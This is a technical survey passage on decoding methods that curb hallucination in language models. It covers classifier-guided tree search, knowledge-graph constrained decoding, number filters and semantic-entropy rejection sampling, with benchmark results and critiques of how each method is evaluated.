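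For each token, the search runs the language model 50 times and the classifier 50 times. FUDGE also runs the classifier up to 50 times but runs the language model only once.

### What KCTS achieved in dialogue

Choi and colleagues tested the method with Flan-T5-XL, a three-billion-parameter model, on conversations in which each reply should draw on a given Wikipedia passage. UniEval, a separate learned evaluator, scored groundedness and naturalness out of 100. The copying measure is based on the number of edits needed to turn the reply into the source passage. An exact copy scores 100, and Choi and colleagues regard 70 or more as a warning sign.

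| Method | Groundedness | Naturalness | Copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 75.7 | 71.7 | 37.1 |
| FUDGE | 83.5 | 73.7 | 54.0 |
| Tree search with a classifier trained on random cuts | 83.9 | 74.5 | 54.2 |
| FUDGE's reweighting with RIPA | 87.9 | 70.3 | 56.6 |
| KCTS (tree search with RIPA) | 91.8 | 62.3 | 51.9 |

Tree search added only 0.4 points of groundedness when scores from the older kind of classifier guided it, but 3.9 with RIPA's scores. Much of the benefit came early in the reply. Guiding only the first five tokens raised groundedness to 85.9.

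Fine-tuning the same model on this task gave better scores than KCTS for both groundedness (95.2) and naturalness (76.4). KCTS is therefore the better choice only when retraining is too expensive or would damage the model's other abilities.

Three people also rated replies in 100 conversations on a three-point scale and marked those that copied the source unnaturally.

| System | Groundedness | Fluency | Marked as copies | Groundedness without copies |
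|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-XL | 1.95 | 2.64 | 12% | 1.81 |
| FUDGE | 2.19 | 2.82 | 21% | 1.97 |
| KCTS | 2.37 | 2.92 | 17% | 2.24 |
| ChatGPT, without the method | 2.62 | 3.00 | 4% | 2.60 |

Copying does not account for the improvement. KCTS gained 0.42 points of groundedness over the unguided model on all replies and 0.43 on those that were not copies. The ratings also give reason to doubt that naturalness fell. UniEval gave ChatGPT a naturalness score of only 57.6, yet the raters gave it full marks for fluency. They also found KCTS more fluent than the unguided model. Naturalness and fluency are slightly different, but the automatic score seems to be a poor measure of how well these replies read.

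Two of the three raters had co-written the paper, and the third was a student at the same institution. A March 2023 version of ChatGPT still beat the guided model on groundedness, so using a stronger model helped more than guiding a weak one.

The experiment also supplied the correct passage every time. A deployed system would have to find its own sources, and KCTS would steer the reply towards any error in them. Even a correct passage may not answer the question. In one conversation, the user asks whether fish protein powder smells and tastes good, but the passage covers only its purity and processing. In the reply generated with KCTS, the powder is a good source of protein and tastes good, and the passage supports neither claim.

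### Penalising unsupported tokens

In 2025, Harary and colleagues revived the scoring of unfinished text, with newer models and more realistic training data. Much of that data consists of model-written summaries with naturally occurring errors. GPT-4 marked the first unsupported phrase in each summary, and the labels change at that phrase, as they do in RIPA.

The resulting detector has one billion parameters. For each likely next token, it estimates the probability p that the source supports the text with that token added. If p is below 0.5, the program adds

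5 × log(p / (1 − p))

to the token's score before the model's scores become probabilities. This multiplies the token's weight by (p / (1 − p))⁵. A token with p = 0.4 keeps about 13% of its weight, and one with p = 0.2 about a thousandth. Tokens above 0.5 keep their full weight, so the detector does not interfere among continuations it considers acceptable.

Harary and colleagues tested this on 2,500 articles from each of the two news collections, with Llama models of three sizes. MiniCheck, a separate entailment model, judged whether the article supported each summary sentence. The table gives the results for XSum.

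| Summarising model | Supported sentences, no guidance | Supported sentences, guided | Seconds, no guidance | Seconds, guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 66.7% | 74.8% | 1.7 | 4.8 |
| 3 billion | 76.2% | 82.4% | 3.1 | 5.4 |
| 8 billion | 81.5% | 87.0% | 5.3 | 7.2 |

With the smallest model, the lookahead method of Wan and colleagues scored 70.9% and took 114 seconds per summary. On XSum, the guided three-billion-parameter model scored slightly higher than the unguided eight-billion-parameter model, took about the same time and used half the memory. On CNN/DM, it scored lower, at 85.8% against 87.9%.

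In a manual review of 60 of the detector's errors, short prefixes explained only one of 30 false acceptances and four of 30 false rejections. A third of the false acceptances happened when the text shared many words with the source but not its meaning, and 43% of the false rejections involved something the source implied but did not state. Detectors that check complete sentences make the same kinds of mistakes, so waiting for the end of the sentence would not remove most of them.

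### When the candidates are too alike

A checker that chooses among finished texts can help only if the texts differ. Pandey and Singh (2026) report a case where the texts did not differ in *Faithfulness-Aware Decoding via Constrained Optimization for Multi-Document Summarization*. Their system, FADCO, summarises groups of news articles. It scores several candidate summaries for support, contradiction and repetition, then selects one. If that summary still fails, FADCO rewrites its worst sentence, making up to three attempts.

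In a trial that used a very small model (18.4 million parameters) on 17 groups of articles, all four beams contained the same text, so six of the eight systems compared had identical scores to four decimal places. These six included greedy decoding, a checker that reordered the beams, and FADCO's own selection step. Pandey and Singh call the identical beams "beam collapse" and attribute them to a model that gives one token more than 90% of the probability step after step.

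That explanation is incomplete, because standard beam search keeps different prefixes. Even when one token has 99% of the probability, the second beam holds a different text with a much lower score. Four identical beams suggest a bug, such as starting from four copies of the same prefix and never removing the duplicates.

Nearly identical beams are a more general problem. *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* (2026) even uses this similarity, taking the second-best beam to get pairs of summaries with minimal differences. If all the candidates contain the same wrong name, even a perfect checker cannot choose a correct one. Larger models do not always have this problem. In Wan and colleagues' experiments, the most faithful summary among the beams improved as the number of beams grew.

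Pandey and Singh propose combining one greedy summary with three random samples, but have not yet reported results. This would give the checker more summaries to choose from, but the average one would be less faithful, because sampling produced the least faithful summaries in the human ratings by Wan and colleagues.

They also point out that a checker can have no effect even when the candidates differ. In their system, log-probability scores differed by 0.05 to 0.40 between candidates, while typical differences in support contributed only about 0.02, so adding the two leaves the order almost unchanged. FADCO therefore converts both scores to ranks before combining them.

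Rewriting was the only one of FADCO's own steps that changed the results. It raised the average MiniCheck score from 0.144 to 0.239. Banning repeated three-token sequences raised it only to 0.194, but did better than rewriting on a measure based on question answering (0.207 against 0.181). The test covered seventeen groups of articles, too few to show which works better.

### Grading a decoder by its own test

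A decoder that selects text by one measure will score well on that measure even if the text has not improved. Wan and colleagues showed this by ranking the same ten XSum beams with one measure at a time. Lower DAE scores are better because DAE counts errors.

| Measure used for ranking | FactCC | DAE errors | QuestEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (most probable beam) | 23.0 | 63.5 | 37.1 |
| FactCC | 41.9 | 63.5 | 37.0 |
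| DAE | 23.3 | 50.8 | 37.3 |
| QuestEval | 23.1 | 60.4 | 41.2 |

Ranking by FactCC nearly doubled the FactCC score but left scores on the other two measures unchanged. A researcher who used FactCC for both ranking and grading would report a large improvement that doesn't appear on either of the other measures. As in any search guided by an imperfect test, part of the gain comes from summaries that FactCC scores too highly.

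The simplest precaution is to leave out scores from any measure that also guided the output, as *Enhancing Factuality through Consensus and Consistency in Summarization* (2026) does when it ranks and evaluates with the same measure. Other papers report them alongside independent scores. In the FADCO trial, the entailment score rose by 59%, but the model that computed it had also guided the rewriting.

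Grading summaries with a different measure from the one that guides decoding does not guarantee an independent evaluation. Harary and colleagues guided the decoder with their own detector and graded its output with MiniCheck, but they also used MiniCheck to choose the threshold below which the penalty applies. In that search, adjusting every token gave the highest MiniCheck score, 87.9 on CNN/DM, compared with 80.7 for the threshold of 0.5. They rejected that setting because the summaries became visibly worse and overlapped less with the reference summaries.

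GPT-4.1 served as a second judge, rating faithfulness from 1 to 5. Its ratings confirmed the direction of the results but not their size. For the smallest model on XSum, it rated unguided summaries 2.53, lookahead 3.03 and the new method 3.13. Lookahead therefore achieved about five-sixths of the new method's gain, compared with about half according to MiniCheck. For the largest model on CNN/DM, the rating rose only from 3.87 to 3.90. GPT-4.1 is not fully independent either, because the related model GPT-4 had marked the errors in the detector's training data.

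Human ratings are the most direct test of faithfulness, and they tend to show smaller gains than automatic metrics. When Wan and colleagues ranked summaries by all four measures combined, the FactCC score rose from 23.0 to 40.1, while the share of summaries that raters found free of errors rose from 43.5% to 49.5%. Their lookahead result is the best supported of those discussed here. Lookahead optimised only BS-Fact, yet DAE errors fell from 63.5% to 50.0%, and outside raters found a 13-point improvement. FactCC alone would have shown almost none of this gain, since it rose only from 23.0 to 23.4.

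## Allowing only what a reference contains: knowledge-graph paths and number checks

A lookup can replace the learned entailment detector when the reference is a finite list, such as a table of facts or the numbers in a document. Checking a token against a list is as exact as checking it against a grammar, and it needs no labelled training data. The text can still be wrong if the list contains errors or the model draws a wrong conclusion from a correct entry.

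### Turning facts into permitted tokens

A knowledge graph stores facts as triples, each linking two entities by a relation. Wikidata and Freebase are large public examples. *Graph-constrained Reasoning* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes GCR, a method that lets a model write only paths that exist in such a graph. A path is a chain of triples in which each one starts from the entity where the previous one ended.

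Take a graph with three triples:

- Australia → capital → Canberra
- Australia → largest city → Sydney
- Canberra → located in → Australian Capital Territory

If a user asks for the capital of Australia, GCR works as follows:

1. The program finds the entities in the question, here only Australia, and collects every path of one or two triples that starts there. This graph has three: the two triples about Australia, and the longer path through Canberra to the Australian Capital Territory.
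2. It writes each path as text, splits the text into tokens and stores them in a prefix tree. Paths with the same beginning share a branch of the tree until they diverge.
3. A small model writes a path under a mask that permits only tokens that continue a branch.
4. When the path ends, the mask switches off and the model adds a candidate answer.
5. Beam search keeps the ten most probable paths with their answers. A larger general-purpose model reads them and writes the final answer, again without a mask.

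The table follows the path to Canberra, with illustrative probabilities. Each name counts as one token.

| Path so far | Model's probabilities | Permitted next |
|---|---|---|
| Australia → | capital 0.70, largest city 0.20, seat of government 0.10 | capital, largest city |
| Australia → capital → | Sydney 0.55, Canberra 0.40, Melbourne 0.05 | Canberra |
| Australia → capital → Canberra | end of path 0.90, located in 0.10 | end of path, located in |

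In the second row, the mask blocks "Sydney" although the model prefers it. A JSON grammar could not make this correction.

Luo and colleagues define the probability of a path w for a question q as

P(w | q) = product over i of P(w_i | q, w_1 … w_{i−1}) × C(w_i | w_1 … w_{i−1}),

where C is 1 if the tokens so far begin some path in the tree, and 0 otherwise. The formula doesn't rescale the permitted tokens, so a finished path keeps the probability that the model originally gave it. The path to Canberra scores 0.70 × 0.40 × 0.90 = 0.25. If the model is certain of every token after "largest city", the path to Sydney scores 0.20. Both paths exist in the graph, so the general-purpose model receives both and has to choose the relevant one.

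### How much the mask adds to accuracy

Luo and colleagues tested GCR on WebQSP and CWQ, two sets of questions based on Freebase. CWQ has more questions that require several steps. They counted a question as answered correctly if any right answer appeared among the predictions. GCR scored 92.6% on WebQSP with ChatGPT as the general-purpose model, and 75.8% on CWQ with GPT-4o-mini. The best competing system scored 90.7% on WebQSP and 69.5% on CWQ, and ChatGPT alone scored 59.3% and 34.7%.

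Most of GCR's accuracy came from training the small model to choose useful paths. Luo and colleagues fine-tuned an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on questions paired with the shortest paths to their answers. Without this training, the same model scored only 28.3% on WebQSP, with the same mask and with ChatGPT still writing the final answer. Every path the model wrote was real, but the score was less than half of what ChatGPT achieved without any graph.

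The paper's claim of "zero reasoning hallucination" refers to the paths. Luo and colleagues found that 100% of them existed in the graph, as the mask guarantees, but they counted only questions the system answered correctly. Without the mask, the share fell to 48.1% on CWQ, while accuracy hardly changed. On WebQSP, both fell substantially.

One of their examples shows how a correct answer can come with a false path. When asked where the American football player JaMarcus Russell is from, the model without a mask gave his birthplace as Tampa in the path, then correctly answered "Mobile, Alabama". With the mask, the path also led to Mobile. This correction helps readers who want to verify an answer, even when the answer stays the same.

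GCR took an average of 3.6 seconds per question on WebQSP and called a language model twice. Think-on-Graph, which explores the graph through repeated prompts, took 16.1 seconds and 11.6 calls. Reasoning on Graphs (RoG), a simpler system that retrieves paths before answering, took 2.6 seconds. Finding the entities and building the tree took about 0.28 seconds of GCR's preparation. The number of paths grows exponentially with their length, and allowing paths of three or four triples instead of two also lowered accuracy in this test.

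### Decoding on Graphs

In *Decoding on Graphs*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) apply a similar mask without training the model. The prompt contains the question's graph and three worked examples. The model alternates between writing triples under the mask and writing comments freely.

Each triple must exist in the graph and share an entity with the question or an earlier triple, so the program rebuilds the tree as the reasoning proceeds. In the Australian example, the tree starts with the two triples about Australia. The triple that places Canberra in the Australian Capital Territory becomes available only after the model has written the triple that names Canberra as the capital.

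Li and colleagues also ran the same prompts without the mask, so this experiment isolates the mask's effect better than the main GCR results do. Across three models and three question sets, the mask raised accuracy by 0.5 to 3.4 percentage points when the program followed a single chain. On 2WikiMultiHop, whose questions all require several steps, the mask reduced the share of generated triples that were absent from the graph or unconnected to the earlier reasoning from 11–20% to zero.

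The triples were still often wrong for the question. Li and colleagues compared them with annotated reasoning chains and scored the overlap on a scale from 0 to 100. The scores ranged from 66 to 76 without the mask and from 69 to 80 with it.

Decoding on Graphs needs as many model runs as ordinary step-by-step reasoning, but updating the tree makes it slower. Its accuracy figures can't be compared with GCR's, because Li and colleagues left out questions whose graph did not contain the answer.

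### Scaling up to Wikidata

Both methods build a small tree for each question, so they first have to find the right part of the graph. *ReFactX* (Pozzi, Palmonari and colleagues, 2025) instead puts 800 million Wikidata facts into one tree. The tree takes up 95 gigabytes on disk, and each tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens, needs its own copy. Looking up permitted tokens added only 1.3% to the time needed to generate 4,000 tokens.

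The model switches the mask on by writing "Fact:". In one example, it looks up the birth date of the film director Danny Boyle. After his name, its most likely next word is "born", but no fact in the tree continues that way, so the mask blocks it. The mask allows "date", which leads to "date of birth" and then to the stored date, 20 October 1956.

The prompt also includes an instruction to answer "I don't know" if the model finds no supporting fact. The table gives results, in percent, for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model using the same prompt with and without the mask. The shares of wrong answers are calculated from the accuracy and precision that Pozzi and colleagues report. The model left the remaining questions unanswered.

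| Question set | No mask: correct | No mask: wrong | Mask: correct | Mask: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mintaka | 82.0 | 16.0 | 56.0 | 5.0 |
| WebQSP | 80.5 | 17.5 | 63.5 | 11.0 |
| 2WikiMultiHop | 56.5 | 35.5 | 81.0 | 5.5 |

The mask reduced wrong answers on all three sets. On 2WikiMultiHop, it also raised the share of correct answers by 24.5 points. On Mintaka and WebQSP, the model could already answer most questions from memory, and the share of correct answers fell by 26 and 17 points because the masked version left some of those questions unanswered. The same Llama model graded the answers, so the exact figures are somewhat uncertain.

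Counting questions are difficult for this method. To say how many films Boyle has directed, the model has to write out every relevant fact and detect when the list is complete. A database query could count the films directly.

### When a real path leads to a wrong answer

A mask can ensure that a path exists, but not that it answers the question. In an example from Luo and colleagues, the question was which electorate the Australian politician Anna Bligh represents. GCR wrote a real path from Bligh through a government position to Queensland and answered "Queensland", but the expected answer was the electoral district of South Brisbane.

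A path can also be relevant without proving the conclusion. Luo and colleagues illustrate paths with the chain "Alice is married to Bob, and Bob is the father of Charlie", and infer that Alice could be Charlie's mother, though she could also be his stepmother. An entailment check on the final answer might catch an unsupported inference like this, but the prefix tree cannot.

Later methods add other restrictions. In *Graph-Mediated Large Language Model Systems in the Agentic Era*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe one that requires compatible types of entities and relations, and another that calibrates sets of paths statistically. They note that whether a path fits the intended question is a separate question.

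Facts missing from the graph cause a different kind of error. When asked who plays Ken Barlow in the British television series *Coronation Street*, GCR answered "Ken Barlow" because the graph did not name the actor, William Roache. *Explore-over-Graph* (2026) reports that RoG's accuracy fell from 88.6% to 78.2% on WebQSP and from 66.1% to 54.2% on CWQ when the graph was made 40% incomplete. RoG retrieves paths and does not mask tokens, but a mask that permits only paths in the graph depends on the same facts.

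The effect of missing facts depends on where they are. In *MissDiag*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026) removed different kinds of facts while keeping the questions and answers the same. Accuracy fell most when they removed facts close to the answer. Removing facts around the entity named in the question often made no difference and sometimes helped, probably because it left fewer distractions.

A claim's absence from the graph is also weak evidence that it is false. Liu and colleagues point out that an empty search result may only mean that the graph is incomplete. But the ReFactX prompt lets the model assume that an event did not happen if it finds no proof. If an obscure event is missing from Wikidata, the model could wrongly deny that it happened.

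If the graph contains a false fact, the mask enforces it. Suppose the first triple in the example read "Australia → capital → Sydney". After "Australia → capital →", the mask would set the probability of "Canberra" to zero, even if the model had given it 0.99. The general-purpose model might still reject the path, because it writes without a mask. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that incorrect facts in a graph can make false reasoning count as faithful. Li and colleagues did not test their method on misleading graphs.

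Standard tests can hide such errors. In *Diagnosing and Addressing Pitfalls in KG-RAG Datasets*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) checked 100 WebQSP questions and 300 CWQ questions by hand, and judged only 52% of the WebQSP sample and 49.3% of the CWQ sample factually correct. One question asks who the president of Peru is "now", and the expected answer is Ollanta Humala, whose term ended in 2016. Both question sets rely on Freebase, so the graph and the expected answer can share an outdated fact, and a high score then partly measures agreement with Freebase. Other flaws, such as incomplete lists of answers, can cause correct answers to be marked wrong.

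### Numbers that must appear in the source

A much simpler reference is the set of numbers in a document. In *Real-time Prevention of Factual Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Beccard (2026) tested a rule that rejects any number written in digits unless it appears in the source. Retrieval-augmented generation means giving a model documents to write from. Hugging Face's *LettucePrevent* (2026), an article on the same experiments, describes the filter and gives each model's results.

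At each step, the filter checks the model's most probable next tokens and strongly penalises those that fail. To save time, it can skip the check when the top token's probability exceeds a set limit. The published sample code sets this limit at 0.9, so a made-up number to which the model assigns a probability of 0.95 would pass unchecked.

Beccard ran three models with and without the rule on 942 summarising tasks from RAGTruth, a dataset for studying hallucination in text based on supplied documents. The table shows how many numbers written as digits in the summaries were not in the source.

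| Model | Without the rule | With the rule | Reduction | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B | 68 | 23 | 66.2% | 5.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 157 | 22 | 86.0% | 9.0% |
| Llama-2 7B | 71 | 25 | 64.8% | 5.8% |

Mistral produced about one such number in every six summaries without the rule and about one in every 43 with it. The rule added 0.5 to 0.8 seconds per summary.

The rule covers only digits, and some models wrote unsupported numbers as words. Counting those, the reduction in unsupported numbers was between 51.9% and 64.8%. About two dozen unsupported digits also remained in each test, whereas a strict ban would have left none. Beccard thinks the most likely cause is beam search, which followed four prefixes at once and could let a suppressed number return through a competing prefix.

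The sample code includes a source text that illustrates the rule's other limits: "Revenue was 2400 million in 2021 and 3100 million in 2022." If a user asks how much revenue grew, the correct calculation is

(3100 − 2400) / 2400 = 0.292, or 29.2%.

The source does not contain "29.2", so the rule rejects the correct answer. It likewise rejects every correct total, difference, average or percentage that the source does not state. The Hugging Face article therefore recommends the rule for extracting information, not for arithmetic.

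False acceptances are just as easy to construct. "Revenue was 2400 million in 2022" passes because both numbers appear in the source, even though it gives the wrong year's revenue. The experiment did not count such errors, because it measured only whether a number appeared in the source.

### A learned detector in the same filter

To cover other factual claims, Beccard replaced the number rule with a learned detector with 68 million parameters. The detector processes text from left to right, so its score for each token depends only on the text up to that point. One pass over a finished answer can therefore train it on every prefix of that answer.

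The experiment used 450 RAGTruth tasks. An existing detector called LettuceDetect counted the unsupported passages.

| Model | Without the filter | With the filter | Change | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B | 1,808 | 1,741 | −3.7% | 102% |
| Mistral 7B | 2,232 | 2,269 | +1.7% | 144% |
| Llama-2 7B | 2,837 | 2,082 | −26.6% | 742% |

Only the change for Llama-2 was statistically significant. For that model, the running time rose from about 10 seconds per answer to about 82, and the slowest answer took 251 seconds.

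The count is also uncertain. LettuceDetect flagged more unsupported passages in Llama-2's answers than in Mistral's, the opposite of what was expected from RAGTruth. Beccard suggests that this may be due to a flaw in LettuceDetect.

Beccard proposes several reasons for the weak results, including the detector's low accuracy. Its F1 score was 0.39 out of 1, compared with 0.36 and 0.29 for the other two detectors in the comparison. It found at most 44.1% of unsupported tokens. If both figures come from the same threshold, about two-thirds of its alarms were false, and each false alarm pushed the model away from a word that the source supported.

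Another proposed cause is a mismatch between tokenizers. Beccard trained the detector on text split by the Llama-3.1 tokenizer and argues that it helped only Llama-2 because the two models split text at matching points. This is doubtful because Llama-2's vocabulary has about 32,000 tokens, like Mistral's, while Llama-3.1's has about 128,000. The filter also checked every token for Llama-2 but skipped many high-confidence tokens for the other two models, which could explain part of the difference. A fair test would use the same skipping rule for all three.

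The training labels are also a problem because annotators marked errors in finished answers. Suppose an answer to the revenue question reads "Revenue was 2400 million in 2022", and an annotator marks everything from "2400" onwards as unsupported. The detector then learns to reject "2400" at a point where the sentence could still have ended correctly with "in 2021". According to the article, no known dataset for this kind of task labels each token based only on the text generated up to that point.

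## Redrawing doubtful sentences: the SHARS experiments

Entailment detectors and number checks need a source text, and many requests come without one. If a user requests a biography of a little-known politician, the program can query the model several times with the same question and compare the answers. A model that has learned the politician's birthplace will usually name the same town each time, while one that has not may name several. *Building Reliable Long-Form Generation via Hallucination Rejection Sampling* (Li, Channing and colleagues, 2026) uses this consistency as a predicate in SHARS, a system that checks each sentence before the model writes the next.

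### Measuring disagreement in meaning

Comparing the wording of the answers would be misleading, because "Canberra" and "It's Canberra" differ only in form. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, compare meanings instead. The program samples several answers to a question and puts two answers in the same group if each entails the other. It then calculates the semantic entropy,

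H = −(sum of p(c) × ln p(c) over all groups c),

where p(c) is the probability of group c. The standard version works this out from the model's token probabilities. A simpler version uses the share of answers in each group and performs about as well.

Suppose a model gives ten answers to the question of what Australia's capital is:

| Meaning | Answers | Share p | −p × ln p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 6 | 0.6 | 0.31 |
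| Sydney | 3 | 0.3 | 0.36 |
| Melbourne | 1 | 0.1 | 0.23 |

The entropy is 0.90. It would be 0 if all ten answers agreed and 2.30 if all ten differed. If the six "Canberra" answers came in three wordings, two of each, and the program counted each wording separately, the entropy would be 1.56 and the model would seem less certain than it is. Entropy measures only how much the answers vary, not whether they are correct. It is fairly high here although most of the answers are right, and it would be 0 if all ten answers were "Sydney", which is wrong.

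Farquhar and colleagues designed the measure to detect what they call confabulations, which are wrong answers that change with the random draw. For example, when they asked a model for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, it sometimes named the right variant of a protein and sometimes a wrong one.

AUROC is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen correct answer a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy based on wording.

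Grouping can wrongly separate answers or wrongly combine them. One model gave the launch date of a television service as "1998" in one answer and "1 October 1998" in two others, and the program treated these as different meanings. OATML's *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024), a plain-language account by the same Oxford research group, reports that the system also once treated "brain" and "central nervous system" as equivalent where the difference mattered.

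A biography needs a further step. If the program only redrew a sentence, one version might describe the person's family and another their career, and the difference would not show whether either was true. Farquhar and colleagues therefore had a model split the text into single claims and, for each claim, write six questions it might answer. The original model answered each question three times, giving 18 short answers per claim, and the program averaged the semantic entropy over the six questions.

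### How an early error spreads

SHARS runs this kind of check during writing because one false statement can lead to others. Zhang, Press and colleagues named this effect hallucination snowballing in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (2023). They gave ChatGPT and GPT-4 three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions about prime numbers, US senators and flight connections. When asked whether 9677 is prime, GPT-4 answered that it is not and gave the false equation 13 × 745 = 9677 as support. When asked separately, it answered correctly that 13 is not a factor of 9677.

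More than 95% of the time, ChatGPT and GPT-4 began with "yes" or "no", before any reasoning, and then justified that answer. In separate sessions, ChatGPT recognised 67% of the false claims in its own justifications, and GPT-4 recognised 87%. Missing knowledge therefore can't explain most of these claims. The more likely cause is that a model continues consistently from what it has already written, which in these cases included a wrong answer.

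Asking the models to reason step by step before answering greatly reduced wrong answers, but an error in an early step could still cause later errors. Raising the temperature did not help.

These questions encourage a model to commit to an answer in its first word, but a request for a biography does not. Zhang and colleagues only hypothesized that snowballing also occurs in open-ended text. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) later reported that hallucinations snowball faster in bigger models.

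If a biography wrongly calls a chemist a footballer, later sentences may include made-up clubs and goals. Checking each sentence as it is generated can remove the first error before it leads to others, whereas a check on the finished text has to catch them all.

### From a draft sentence to a verdict

The details and figures below come from the website Paper Notes, which summarises *Building Reliable Long-Form Generation via Hallucination Rejection Sampling*. The procedure for each sentence is:

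1. The model drafts a sentence.
2. A language model splits it into claims, each paired with the person or thing it concerns.
3. It writes several questions about each claim, and the model answers each question several times.
4. The program averages the semantic entropy over a claim's questions and rejects the claim if the average exceeds a threshold.
5. If every claim passes, the program keeps the sentence. If none passes, it discards the sentence. If only some pass, a language model writes a new sentence from those claims.
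6. The model drafts the next sentence, and the cycle repeats until the text ends, reaches its length limit or produces a set number of wholly rejected sentences in a row.

For example, a draft might read "She was born in Leeds, studied chemistry and won a national chess title". If its three claims have entropies of 0, 0.3 and 1.1 and the threshold is 0.6, the program keeps "She was born in Leeds and studied chemistry".

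Stopping after repeated failures is a form of abstention. The user gets no biography if it happens at the beginning and a shorter one if it happens later.

The detector, HalluSE, changes the original method in three ways. It pairs each claim with its subject, which prevents questions in which "he" or "the company" could refer to several things. Its instructions for writing questions call for a single clear expected answer. It also requires the model to list all valid answers each time. Without the third change, if a person was both a chemist and a politician, asking for "her profession" might produce each answer half the time, with an entropy of 0.69 although both are true. If the model lists both professions every time, the entropy falls to 0.

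When SHARS rejects a sentence, it temporarily leaves the sentence in place and lets the model continue from there, which encourages a move to a new subject. Drawing again from the same point often repeats the error. SHARS hides the rejected sentence during the test questions, since the model might otherwise repeat the error consistently and pass.

### Biographies by Qwen3-32B

The main experiment used FactScore, a benchmark that measures factual precision, the share of claims in generated biographies that Wikipedia supports. The table compares ordinary greedy decoding, an earlier self-checking method called Self-Endorse, and SHARS at two settings, one favouring information and the other precision.

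| Method | Response rate | Supported claims per answer | Unsupported claims per answer | Factual precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 99.5% | 9.7 | 8.8 | 52.4% |
| Self-Endorse | 91.8% | 8.4 | 4.9 | 63.2% |
| SHARS, more information | 92.9% | 11.7 | 4.2 | 73.5% |
| SHARS, more precision | 82.4% | 11.1 | 3.1 | 78.4% |

SHARS raises the number of supported claims because the model writes new sentences to replace the rejected ones, which a filter that only deleted claims could not do. More than a quarter of the claims at the first setting, and more than a fifth at the second, still have no support in the reference, though some of these may be true facts that Wikipedia omits.

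The averages per answer hide the cost of refusals. If they cover only the biographies that the system wrote, 100 requests produce the following totals:

| Method | Supported claims | Unsupported claims |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 965 | 876 |
| SHARS, more information | 1,087 | 390 |
| SHARS, more precision | 915 | 255 |

The information setting produces about 13% more supported claims and 55% fewer unsupported ones than greedy decoding. The stricter setting removes another 135 unsupported claims, but it also removes 172 supported ones and causes ten or eleven more refusals. It makes sense only where a false statement does considerably more harm than a missing true one.

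Refusing the hardest requests can itself raise precision, so part of the improvement may not come from better writing. If every claim in the biographies that SHARS refused would have been unsupported, and those biographies would have been of average length, removing them from the greedy results would raise precision from 52.4% to about 56% at the information setting and 63% at the stricter one. Refusals would then account for at most roughly 4 of the 21 points gained at the first setting and 11 of the 26 at the second.

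SHARS needs about 10 to 50 times as much computation as greedy decoding, and most of that probably goes to testing. With the 18 answers per claim that Farquhar and colleagues used, a biography of 16 claims would require 288 short answers, not counting rejected drafts. At equal precision, SHARS used a third to a half as much computation as Self-Endorse.

The method also worked with a much smaller model, Qwen3-4B, where precision rose by 16 to 24 points.

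### What rewriting, redrawing and the detector contribute

An ablation, which changes one part of a system at a time, shows how much SHARS depends on rewriting mixed sentences. "Continue" means the model drafts the next sentence with the rejected one still in its context, and "redraw" means it samples again without the rejected one. The versions in this table ran at different settings from the main experiment, so their results can be compared only with one another.

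| How the model replaces a sentence | Rewriting | Response rate | Factual precision | Relative time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | yes | 91.8% | 69.4% | 1.00 |
| Redraw | yes | 95.6% | 64.8% | 1.01 |
| Continue | no | 54.4% | 73.5% | 1.60 |
| Redraw | no | 40.1% | 76.2% | 1.55 |

Without rewriting, one doubtful claim makes the whole sentence fail. Suppose each sentence has three claims and each claim has an independent 70% chance of passing. All three pass only 34% of the time, so 66% of sentences fail, and the chance of five failures in a row at the start of the text is about 12%. With rewriting, a sentence fails only if all three claims fail, which happens 2.7% of the time, and five failures in a row almost never occur.

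The versions without rewriting have higher precision, but they answer only about half of the requests, presumably the ones about people the model knows best. The table therefore doesn't show that rewriting introduces errors. Paper Notes reports that small and medium-sized models did better when they composed a sentence from a list of accepted claims than when they deleted the rejected parts.

The comparison between continuing and redrawing complicates the snowballing explanation. If a false sentence in the context always led to more falsehoods, continuing from it should lower precision. With rewriting, however, continuing gave precision 4.6 points higher than redrawing, although the response rate was lower. Moving to a new subject may help more than the false sentence hurts, or the checks may catch most of the errors that follow. Applying the same checks and rewriting to finished biographies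 would test more directly how much checking before continuing helps.

The choice of detector seems to matter less than the procedure that uses it. When a simple measure based on token probabilities replaced HalluSE, precision still reached 70.1%, well above that of greedy decoding. But precision alone isn't enough to compare the methods, because a strict threshold can raise it by causing more refusals.

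HalluSE itself is far from dependable. Farquhar and colleagues built FactualBio, a set of 150 claims from biographies, 45 of them false. On this set, HalluSE's AUROC with Qwen3-32B was 72.9%. The unmodified method scored 66.2%, and asking the model whether a claim is true after showing it alternative answers scored 69.8%. Differences of a few points are uncertain in a set this small.

The error rate of a detector with an AUROC of 72.9% depends on its threshold. If the scores of true and false claims follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that rejects 10% of true claims catches only about 34% of false ones, while one that rejects 30% of true claims catches about 63% of false ones.

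Under the same assumption, running such a detector once over the greedy biographies and deleting whatever it rejected would mean losing about half of the true claims to reach a precision of 73.5%. SHARS can tolerate such losses because it then drafts new sentences, which is also why it uses so much compute.

### Errors the model repeats every time

A better threshold cannot help with a false claim that all the answers agree on. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call these self-consistent errors. They counted a wrong answer as self-consistent if 15 further samples all had the same meaning. Across four models and two question sets, semantic entropy had an AUROC between 0.36 and 0.54 on these errors, often worse than chance, and between 0.82 and 0.92 on other errors.

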